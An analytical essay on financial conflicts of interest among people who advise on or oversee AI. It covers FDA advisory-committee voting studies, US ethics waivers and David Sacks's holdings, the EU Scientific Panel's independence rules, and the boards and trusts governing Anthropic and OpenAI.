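Recusal improves decisions only if the people who leave would have made them worse. The main evidence again comes from the FDA's drug committees. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members were absent because of recusal.

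"Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings" (JAMA, 2006) reports a weak relationship between some types of conflict and how people voted. Excluding the conflicted voters made the margin less favourable to the drug under review at most meetings, but it never changed which side had the majority.

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analyzed a larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It found, as GAO also notes, that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in that company's favor. Their odds of doing so were 49% higher than those of members with no ties. If 60% of members with no ties supported the company, about 69% of those with an exclusive tie would. Members who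 sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds of members with no ties, so about 88% of them would support it.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties. Perhaps their interests cancelled out, or companies compete to hire the experts with the most independent reputations. Either way, a board that decides recusals by counting ties could exclude the wrong people. An AI expert who has consulted for five developers may judge one developer's model more fairly than an expert who has consulted only for that developer. This wouldn't hold for a rule that affects the whole industry, because all five ties would bias the expert in the same direction.

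Neither study shows that money changed anyone's vote. Companies often hire experts who already like their products, and such experts might have voted the same way unpaid. The studies also leave out the people whom the FDA had excluded, who may have had the strongest conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that removing the votes of members with conflicts would not have changed any majority. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a persuasive member with a conflict could have swayed several colleagues who had none during the meeting.

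### What recusal misses

Recusal depends on members reporting their own interests. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. This is hard to accept when the government runs a public database of company payments to doctors, and officials could ask members about any entries that may be wrong. The inspectors who audited the CDC's advisers caught many omissions just by comparing disclosure forms with CVs. AI companies have no general duty to report payments to researchers, so an AI board would have less to check against, but it could at least read members' published papers, which often name their funders.

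A recused expert can also return as a guest speaker. The FDA invites guest speakers to present research to its committees, and it can let one with a conflict take part without a formal waiver if the speaker states the interest aloud for the record. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their financial interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies. The arrangement is a good compromise for AI boards if they use it carefully, since it could let a company's scientist dominate a meeting without being a member. A researcher from the company can explain how its model works, answer questions and leave before the members discuss what to recommend.

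Recusal works badly when too many members have the same conflict. The US president's science council, PCAST, has 15 members, who are probably subject to section 208. If it had to advise on an export rule for advanced chips, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD would need to recuse themselves. Sergey Brin, Safra Catz, Michael Dell, Larry Ellison and Mark Zuckerberg all have large stakes in companies that buy, sell or rent out computing power, and Marc Andreessen's firm invests in many more. If an ethics official found that the rule would have a direct and predictable effect on the holdings of these six as well, seven members would remain. They would include one university physicist and two nuclear energy executives, but nobody who runs a chip company.

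## Waivers, divestment and the argument that experts are scarce

Recusal is impractical when a member would have to sit out most of the work. For example, an adviser whose whole job is AI policy would have little left to do after recusing themselves from AI matters. In such cases, the government can refuse to appoint the person, require them to sell the interest, or give them a written waiver.

A board that turns away an expert with a conflict of interest loses their advice, while requiring the expert to sell the conflicting investment costs the expert money. A waiver avoids both losses but exposes the public to the risk of biased advice. People who defend waivers for AI advisers usually argue that there are too few experts for the government to be strict with them.

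### The two waiver tests

Section 208, the US criminal statute on conflicts of interest, allows two kinds of individual waiver. The first, under section 208(b)(1), is available to any federal employee. The official who appoints the employee may excuse an interest that seems too small to compromise the integrity of the employee's work. Under the regulations, the official should consider the size of the interest, its share of the employee's assets, the employee's role and the sensitivity of the matter.

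Section 208(b)(3) applies only to special government employees, the part-time officials who make up most advisory committees. The official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, so a large interest does not rule out a waiver. The factors suggested in the regulations include how hard it would be to find a similarly qualified person without the conflict, so the argument that experts are scarce is already part of US law.

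Suppose a hardware engineer on a committee about chip security has $600,000 in savings, half of it in Nvidia shares. She should fail the first test, because half her savings is a substantial interest. She might pass the second if few other people understand the circuits the committee is studying. The second test seems more honest for serious conflicts, because the official has to admit that the interest is large and explain why this person is worth the risk.

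Under either test, an official must obtain the waiver before starting the work. In an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics, a State Department nominee promises to stay out of matters that pose a conflict of interest unless they "first obtain a written waiver" or qualify for an exemption.

### Selling, and what it costs

Divestment removes the interest, so nobody has to predict how a member will behave or track which meetings they attend, but it can produce a large tax bill. Since 1989, US officials who must sell an asset have been able to apply for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the capital gains tax. Fortune (2024) reported that four members of President Biden's cabinet, including Janet Yellen and Antony Blinken, had sought to use certificates, and that two tax specialists did not regard the relief as a loophole.

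Suppose a new official has to sell $1 million of Nvidia shares that cost her $100,000. At the top federal rate, she would owe about $214,000 in tax on the gain. With a certificate, she can put the whole $1 million into government bonds or a diversified fund and pay the tax when she sells those. The certificate only delays the tax (the eCFR's term is "deferred recognition of capital gain").

Special government employees can't get a certificate. This is a serious gap for AI boards, because a professor who advises the government for six days a year would have to pay the full $214,000 at once. Many people would sensibly decline the seat. Congress could extend certificates to part-time advisers on condition that they don't buy the shares back for a few years, which would make it much easier to insist that advisers sell.

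Shares in private companies are harder to sell than publicly traded shares, whatever the tax rate. The owner may need the company's permission, and the only buyers may want a large discount. Even after selling, a board member may still have friends at the company or hope to work there later.

A blind trust does little to remove a conflict of interest until the trustee sells the assets the member put into it. An independent trustee manages the trust without telling the member what it holds, but the member still knows what went in. The US rules therefore treat the original assets as a conflict until the trustee reports having sold them or their value falls below $1,000. A trustee can sell listed shares in a few weeks, but if a stake in a private AI company can't be sold for five years, the conflict remains for that time.

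### What David Sacks sold and kept

The most important test of these rules in AI policy is the appointment of David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Donald Trump named him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, and he served as a special government employee from January 2025 until March 2026. Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited a press report that the White House had scaled the role back because Sacks did not want to divest from Craft or take a full-time job that required formal confirmation.

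| | Sold, or in the process of selling | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana; shares in Coinbase and Robinhood | Stakes in private crypto companies, held through Craft; two funds that held or could later buy crypto assets |
| AI | Holdings including Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI | Stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, by the *New York Times*'s count |

Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally, according to Fortune (2025). Craft's sales mattered because section 208 treats a business partner's interests as the official's own.

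The White House issued the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the White House counsel, David Warrington, as excusing any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks could therefore work on rules for all crypto companies, but this waiver did not cover, for example, a lawsuit against one company he part-owned.

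Warrington used the first test, under section 208(b)(1). He acknowledged in the memo that Sacks's work could change the value of Sacks's investments. But the private crypto stakes Sacks kept came to less than 3.8% of his total investment assets, and Warrington concluded that this share was too small to affect Sacks's integrity.

This reasoning favours the very rich. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, put Sacks's estimated net worth at $2 billion. If his investment assets came to about the same amount, 3.8% of them would be $76 million. An adviser with $1 million in savings might have $60,000 of listed shares in companies affected by an industry-wide rule. She would be over the $50,000 exemption, so she would have to recuse herself or ask for a waiver. Those shares would be about 6% of her assets, so by the percentage measure her conflict would be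 worse than Sacks's.

Using percentages makes some sense, since a billionaire may care less about $1 million than a professor does. But $76 million is enormous by Thompson's standard of normal earnings in the profession. An official could reasonably consider both measures and refuse a waiver when either is high.

The date of the second waiver, which covers AI, is less clear. Loizos (2025) wrote in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that the White House issued it in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported only that the White House posted the memo online on Friday 13 June. The memo may have been signed earlier.

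The exact date could matter a lot. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, says Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips. It also says he held investments in the company that makes Nvidia's chips and in other AI companies. If he still owned enough of these investments in May for section 208 to apply, he needed a waiver before the talks, and possibly one that covered a deal between specific parties. None of these accounts establishes that he broke the law. A published list of his holdings with sale dates would probably be enough to determine quickly whether he needed a waiver.

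### The missing amounts

In late 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* quotes the newspaper as saying that his public ethics filings did not give the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes or the dates of the sales he had promised.

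The count of 449 is hard to interpret without the value of each stake. The total would be $449,000 if each stake were worth $1,000, and $449 million if each were worth $1 million. The count also depends on what qualifies as a tie to AI, because by 2025 many software companies used AI somewhere in their products.

The White House, however, said that Sacks had begun or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict, according to a statement quoted in Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times*. Both figures could be true if the White House measured by value while the newspaper counted companies, or if the White House did not regard most of the 449 as potential conflicts. Protos objected that the White House gave no proof.

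The Senate Banking Committee's Democrats had asked for much of this information in May 2025. Warren wanted the ethics office to state the total value of Sacks's investments and to ask his permission to publish his confidential disclosure form. She also asked whether he had finished selling three crypto holdings that he was still "in the process of divesting" in March. A White House spokeswoman later said he had addressed potential conflicts before starting the job. That seems inconsistent with the unfinished sales, unless agreeing to sell counts as addressing the conflicts.

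### His defence and Clark's criticism

Sacks's main defence is that the job cost him money. He said on his podcast that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars in promising companies "at a substantial cost to my net worth" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, an NPR report, 2025). This is plausible, because as a special government employee he could not postpone the tax on his gains, and he missed any later rise in the value of what he sold.

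But the cost of the sales doesn't measure what he could gain from the investments he kept. An adviser can lose $50 million by selling some shares and still gain $60 million from a policy that raises the price of the rest. Outsiders can't work out his net gain or loss without the missing values and dates.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. "Approved" seems too strong, at least for the crypto waiver. According to the memo, as quoted in the Senate Banking Committee letter, the White House consulted the ethics office, but the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier. A waiver excuses a conflict, so a person with no conflicts would not need one.

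Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

Clark's complaint about the analysis is the stronger part of the criticism. Warrington worked for the president who wanted Sacks in the job, and nobody independent had to agree with him. It's much harder to show that the waivers were meant to enrich Sacks, whose wealth makes it less likely that he took an unpaid post mainly for money. The comparison with a pardon isn't quite right, because a pardon forgives a crime, whereas a valid waiver means that no crime takes place. The reasoning behind a waiver therefore needs to be good.

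Sacks's lawyers also argued that Congress created the special government employee category to bring in people with private interests, and that Democratic administrations had used it for advisers such as Anita Dunn and Huma Abedin. That is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular waiver was justified. The lawyers also pointed out that the *Times* had dropped a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that never took place.

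### Did he stay under 130 days?

In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which she and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked towards the 130-day yearly limit for special government employees. If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. The White House had earlier told reporters that he counted only the days he worked as an adviser, and Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

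Sacks could have stayed within the 130-day limit, though narrowly. He had said he would spend half his time in Washington, which would be about 125 of the roughly 250 working days in a US federal year. There had been 167 business days by the date of the letter, so he would have exceeded the limit by then only if he had worked on more than three-quarters of them.

Splitting his weeks between two cities would not have been enough to keep him under the limit on days worked, because an hour of drafting in California counts as a day, just as a White House meeting does. Exceeding the limit would not have changed his status for that year, though. The strongest objection is that the public had no count of his days. An agency could publish a monthly total of days worked for each special government employee without revealing anything private.

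When Sacks left in March 2026, he said he was no longer a special government employee, a change AI Directory linked to the 130-day limit. He remained co-chair of the president's science council. In May, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that the president had abruptly postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks passed on companies' worries about it. In June the president signed a version that cut a voluntary review period for advanced models from 90 days to 30. According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks welcomed the change because it let laboratories take part without delaying their models.

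Sacks may well have been right about the delay. But the episode shows that a time limit does little when an adviser keeps his influence with the president. If he is a special government employee again as co-chair, the second waiver test could now apply to him, because the council is an advisory committee. The White House would then have to explain why it needed him in particular.

### The scarcity argument

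That explanation would probably be that companies employ most of the people who understand advanced AI, that strict rules keep those people out of government, and that the government should accept their conflicts of interest because advice from people who understand less does more harm.

Shontell, the editor of *Fortune*, made this case for Sacks after the *Times* article. She asked whether readers would rather have AI policy shaped by an experienced investor or by someone like Orrin Hatch, the senator who, at 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 what Facebook's business model was. Sacks told her that people from think tanks "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works".

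The claim that expertise is concentrated in the industry has a lot of truth in it. Companies build the leading models and keep many details of their training secret, so only insiders know, for example, how often a safety test gets skipped before a release. But people take much of that knowledge with them when they leave. Governments also need skills that companies don't monopolise, such as judging whether a test measures what its designers think it does. Sacks is an investor, and his knowledge of start-ups and markets is useful, but former investors who have sold their holdings have a good deal of it too.

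Whether strict rules keep experts out depends on the rule. A ban on company employees excludes everyone who won't resign, while a duty to sell holdings excludes only those who refuse or can't. A stricter rule might have lost Sacks, who was reportedly reluctant to leave Craft. The argument that strict rules keep experts out is strongest for researchers with private shares, who might have to choose between a few days of public service and most of their wealth.

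The last step of the argument is the weakest. Shontell makes Sacks look indispensable by comparing him with Hatch, whom nobody proposed for the job. Sacks should instead be compared with the best candidate who had no conflict or was willing to divest. If that person knew nearly as much, the waiver secured only a little extra knowledge. Neither Sacks's defenders nor his critics seem to have named such a candidate, though the argument depends on that comparison.

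A conflict of interest also does more harm in a more powerful post. Sacks co-wrote the administration's AI action plan and was a key voice for loosening limits on chip exports, according to the Revolving Door Project. One conflicted member of a large panel can do much less damage. The scarcity argument is therefore stronger for a seat on a big committee than for a job like Sacks's, where one person's judgement could decide the policy.

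The US Food and Drug Administration needed only one waiver for a financial conflict in 17 meetings on opioids, which suggests that waivers can be rare even in a field with close ties to industry. AI may be different, because companies' lead over universities is probably larger than in medicine, but the EU has now tested this possibility.

### How the EU filled 60 seats

The EU's Scientific Panel advises on the same models that Sacks's policies affected. Article 10(2) of the European Commission regulation bars from membership anyone who is an employee of an AI provider, or has a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", and there is no waiver.

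If experts without such ties were scarce, the Commission should have struggled to fill the panel. It also had to draw at least four-fifths of the members from the EU or three neighbouring countries, with no more than three from any one of those countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that the smallest countries could each supply someone ready for the work. He also reported that hundreds of people had applied.

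The European Commission filled all 60 seats on the panel, the legal maximum. The members include at least one national of every member state, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and several well-known AI safety researchers. Besides academics, the panel includes people from non-profits, such as Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026).

This is good evidence against the strong version of the scarcity argument, that a serious AI body can't function without people on company payrolls. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a full panel may still lack knowledge only current insiders have. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, for example, knows less each month about how the company works.

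The regulation gives the panel other ways to get that knowledge. Three members can ask for a public hearing with outside parties, including companies. Company scientists can explain their models there without voting on the panel's conclusions. A member who leads a task can also, with the support of a third of the panel, ask the Commission to demand information from an AI provider. Because the Commission can refuse, these procedures don't fully replace having insiders on the panel, but they remove much of the reason to appoint them.

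The EU lets some experts with conflicts serve under restrictions. Under the guidance attached to the European Commission's call for candidates, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings or the drafting of an opinion, or making them abstain from particular votes. These restrictions are much better than a blanket waiver, because they keep the expert out of conflicted work while the panel still gets their help on everything else. The Commission should publish any restrictions beside the member's name, which it has not done on the panel's main web page.

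### People who test models under agreements

Article 10(2) is hardest to apply to experts from organisations that specialise in testing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the 60 members, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release. Hjalmar Wijk, another member, has worked at METR, which evaluates models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An organisation normally has to agree on access and confidentiality with the company before it can test an unreleased model.

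Zenner thought the panel needed these people. Few others have experience finding dangerous abilities in a model they did not build. If the bar excluded them, that would support the scarcity argument after all.

The call is stricter than the regulation on this point. It excludes any candidate "in a contractual relationship with a provider", whereas the regulation does so only if the contract could affect the candidate's independence. The call's wording is unworkable if taken literally, because anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, and a panel on AI models needs members who have used them. The regulation is the binding text, so officials should ask whether the particular contract could sway the expert.

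Whether the bar applies also depends on who signed the contract. If METR or Apollo signs an agreement with an AI company, its employees arguably have no contract with that company themselves. A freelance researcher who signs a $2,000 contract to attack a new model for a weekend does. The freelancer is therefore more likely to be barred than the head of an organisation that might depend on the same company for much of its income, even though the head has far more to lose. Officials could correct this by treating an organisation's contract as its leaders' own, as section 208 does with an employer's financial interests.

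Readers would naturally look for these ties in the members' published declarations. Free access to an unreleased model probably belongs under the question on research support, but the form doesn't cover the terms of the agreement. A reader would want to know whether the company pays for the tests, can delay publication, or can withdraw access after a bad result. An unpaid evaluator who may publish anything is fairly independent, but much less so if the company must consent to publication.

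A tester can also learn things in confidence that the panel needs to know. Suppose the panel is considering an alert about a model that one member tested under a confidentiality agreement. The member can't share what they know, and it would be awkward to vote as though they didn't know it. The Commission could keep that member off the task and send its questions to the company, which can release the tester from the agreement. The Commission would lose the tester's judgement on that model but could still use it on all the others.

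### Professors with company money

Most of the panel's members work at universities, so the bar on employees and contractors does little to address the most common tie to industry, a research grant. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL thought the Commission could not manage such conflicts. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, as saying that a conflict of interest "must be eliminated".

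ICCL argued that the Commission would easily find 60 impartial academics because European governments already fund the best in their fields. If it didn't, ICCL said, conflicted experts could be considered for the separate Advisory Forum. But in the same letter it quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the chief US antitrust official, as saying that in several fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If that was also true of AI, impartial academics would be harder to find than ICCL expected.

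*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that ICCL cited, is the best-known attempt to measure the problem. It compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. More than half of the AI faculty who disclosed their funding at four prominent universities had received some from large technology companies. That figure doesn't distinguish a professor whose laboratory depends on Google's money from one who won a small award ten years ago. Companies seek out famous departments most, so the share is probably lower at a typical European university, though there is little good evidence either way.

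With hundreds of applications for 60 seats, the EU panel would have more than enough candidates without industry money even if half the applicants had it. Such experts would be harder to find in narrow specialities and small countries. If only two people in Malta understood model evaluation and both had company grants, a ban on members with industry funding would leave the country with no expert or with someone who knows much less. The ban would also favour researchers at rich universities, who can more easily do without computing power from companies.

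Zenner argued that a panel can include some members with industry ties if enough others have none and the panel is impartial as a group. The best researchers often have such ties through grants, testing contracts or policy work. His position seems more realistic than ICCL's, provided the ties are public and varied. A member with a Google grant and one with an OpenAI grant may check each other's judgement of a Google model, but not of a rule that would cost every developer money.

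Balance across 60 people also helps little if the three assigned to a task all have grants from the company whose model they are assessing, because those three do the writing and the other 57 mostly react to the draft. The Commission should therefore apply Zenner's test to each small team. It could nearly always find a lead author who takes no money from the company and let a funded specialist contribute.

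## Boards and trusts inside AI companies

Company law covers the conflicts of interest of the trustees and directors who oversee an AI company from inside. They are not government officials, so section 208 and the federal gift rules do not apply to them. They file no declaration with a government ethics office, and no contact log covers their meetings. Company law mainly protects shareholders from directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense, but the public has more reason to worry that a director will release a model too early to make money for shareholders.

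### What company law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware. The state's company law requires directors, under a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests ahead of their own. The duty doesn't ban deals in which a director has a stake.

Delaware changed section 144 of its company law in March 2025 to give more protection to deals in which a company's directors or executives have a personal stake. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company owns a tenth of a power company and wants the AI company to buy $500 million of electricity from it. The deal is now generally safe from a shareholder's lawsuit if directors without a stake approve it, knowing the important facts and acting in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by shareholders without a stake also protects it, and so does proof that it was fair. The chief executive doesn't have to leave the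 room, though staying would be a weak form of recusal on a government board.

The 2025 law also makes directors' independence harder to challenge. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a court will normally presume that the director has no stake in a deal they are not a party to. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to rebut that presumption.

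Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this form lets directors pursue shareholders' financial interests together with a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing these aims. A director with $1 billion of Anthropic shares can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable model for more safety tests, while a federal official with $16,000 of the same shares would need a waiver to work on a government decision about that model.

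The Delaware rule is practical because companies often pay directors partly in shares, and a stricter rule would give most directors a conflict in every major decision. But it excuses the interest that most clearly fits Thompson's definition. Members of the public can't sue over how a board strikes the balance. Shareholders can, but in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

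Stock exchanges have their own tests of whether a director is independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in a year on top of board fees. Payments between the company and an organisation where the director is an executive also count if they exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), so a customer could pay it $1.6 billion and the customer's chief executive could still pass this test as an Anthropic director. The board itself must also decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

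Listed companies must report their dealings above $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, large voting shareholder or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. A company going public must report three years of such dealings. Directors and senior executives of listed companies must also report trades in the company's shares within two business days, while US officials get 45 days. A private company has to publish almost none of this. Anyone can obtain a private Delaware company's charter from the state, but not its shareholder list, its agreements with investors or its conflict-of-interest policy.

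### Anthropic's trust before and after the share sale

For three years, outsiders knew Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly from the company's own description. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic first published in 2023, described it as a body of five "financially disinterested" people who would eventually elect most of the board. The company wanted directors to answer to someone other than investors on decisions that could affect the whole world, such as whether to test a model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

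Critics objected that nobody could check this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms the company had not published. On 7 October 2026, loops (2026) urged Anthropic in *Anthropic's corporate structure* to release the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might require the trustees to appoint certain directors. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, still called the trust opaque.

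Four days later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 attached documents. Securities law requires such disclosure to inform investors, but the filing also gave critics the disclosure they had requested for years.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares, neither of which carries any right to profits. The trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Because of the founders' majority, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from having a majority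 of independent directors.

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. They can't block a dangerous release but can replace the directors who approve it.

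Anthropic's 2023 description mentions no recusal rule for trustees. The charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break a tied vote among directors unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter, as loops noted.

### Trustees with other jobs

The clearest case of a trustee acting on a conflict is Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, a research institute that advises governments. One of Anthropic's five founding trustees, he left in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic. Recusal would not have helped much, because the conflict was at least as serious for RAND. A government reading RAND's advice on AI rules could reasonably have wondered whether it was influenced by the chief executive's role in overseeing Anthropic. Another founding trustee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left in April 2024 to join the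 US government's AI safety institute.

The trust has not applied Matheny's standard to everyone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke is a former Federal Reserve chairman. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that also publishes on AI policy and chip exports. His two posts seem to overlap much as Matheny's did. He and the trust may have agreed safeguards privately, but it would help to explain briefly in public why one overlap was acceptable and the other was not.

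Jay Kreps, a director who held one of the seats the trust fills, resigned in May 2026, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest, though that is only a guess.

### What "directly" leaves out

Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On the ordinary meaning of "directly", the ban covers less than the rules for US officials do.

| Trustee's interest | Direct holding? | Under the rules for US officials |
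|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of Anthropic shares | Yes | A conflict |
| A spouse's $50,000 of Anthropic shares | No | A conflict, because the official is treated as the owner |
| Anthropic shares owned by the charity the trustee runs | No | A conflict, for the same reason |
| $200,000 of Amazon shares | No | Probably a conflict in a decision that affects Amazon's stake |
| A broad index fund that includes Anthropic | No | Exempt |
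| A founder's gift to the charity the trustee runs | No | Usually no financial conflict, but perhaps an appearance of one |

The Amazon row matters because, according to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% after the share sale. Many ordinary investors own shares in both Amazon and Google, and moving those shares into a blind trust would at first do little to reduce a conflict of interest.

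Gifts are a bigger problem than shares, because two of the four trustees run non-profits that depend on donations, and Anthropic's founders are about to become some of the largest donors in the world. Each founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price of $83, the seven founders' pledges are worth roughly $112 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into a fund that can give to non-profits, and it matches some donations.

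Suppose a co-founder gives $50 million to a health charity whose chief executive is a trustee. The trustee owns no shares and receives no money personally, but now has a reason not to annoy the donor. Even the hope of a gift could have this effect. Nasdaq's independence test covers company payments to a charity that a director runs, but not trustees or a founder's personal gifts. A sensible rule would bar Anthropic, its fund and its founders from giving to a trustee's employer during the trustee's term and for two years afterwards. If poor countries would lose too much medicine as a result, the trustee should leave the trust.

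Outsiders can check very little of this. Anyone can now read that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, charges 9% interest on the notes that pay for it, but securities law does not make trustees publish their own or their spouses' investments, or their employers' donors. Trustees could fill in the form that the EU's Scientific Panel uses and put it online.

### Who can overrule the trustees

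The trustees' independence matters less if people with a financial stake can overrule them. In 2023 Anthropic said that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without it. The company said it allowed this because the trust was an experiment and might need repair. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power.

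Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a much better defence against outside investors than against insiders, who own shares worth billions and would lose most from a long delay to a model. The founders may well care more about safety than ordinary shareholders do, but the public would then be relying on their character, which the trust was supposed to make unnecessary. Founders can also control votes on shares they do not own. Rijo reported that two charities have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable power to vote their shares.

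Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety research, although the filing lists it among the trust's areas of expertise. This is partly because the trust avoids conflicts of interest, and the people who know most about AI safety tend to work for AI companies, their testers or the government. The trustees could hire advisers on AI safety, or fill the vacant fifth seat with someone like Christiano.

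Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the structure. Signs of that pressure might appear in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust. The company plans to repeat the report every year. In a useful commentary, the trustees would name a decision on which they and the company disagreed.

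### OpenAI's two boards

At OpenAI, largely the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and the operating company it controls. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. Zico Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also join the company's board. The foundation's stake is worth far more than its other assets, so even a director who thinks only of the charity has a financial reason to want the company to grow.

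The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can stop the release of a model. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

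The first condition is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, under which Anthropic's directors may weigh safety against profit. But it would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants a quick release can nearly always give a reason that seems to serve the mission, such as staying ahead of a less careful rival. The conditions also deal mainly with who holds power over safety, and much less with what directors own.

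The committee has become more independent since OpenAI set it up in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was originally a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when Kolter became chair. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses. OpenAI used Gray Swan's platform to test its o3-mini model in early 2025. Gray Swan has worked with several developers, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI alone, but the committee should still have someone other than Kolter judge any test that Gray Swan ran. Whether it does so is not public.

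### Altman's investments and the directors'

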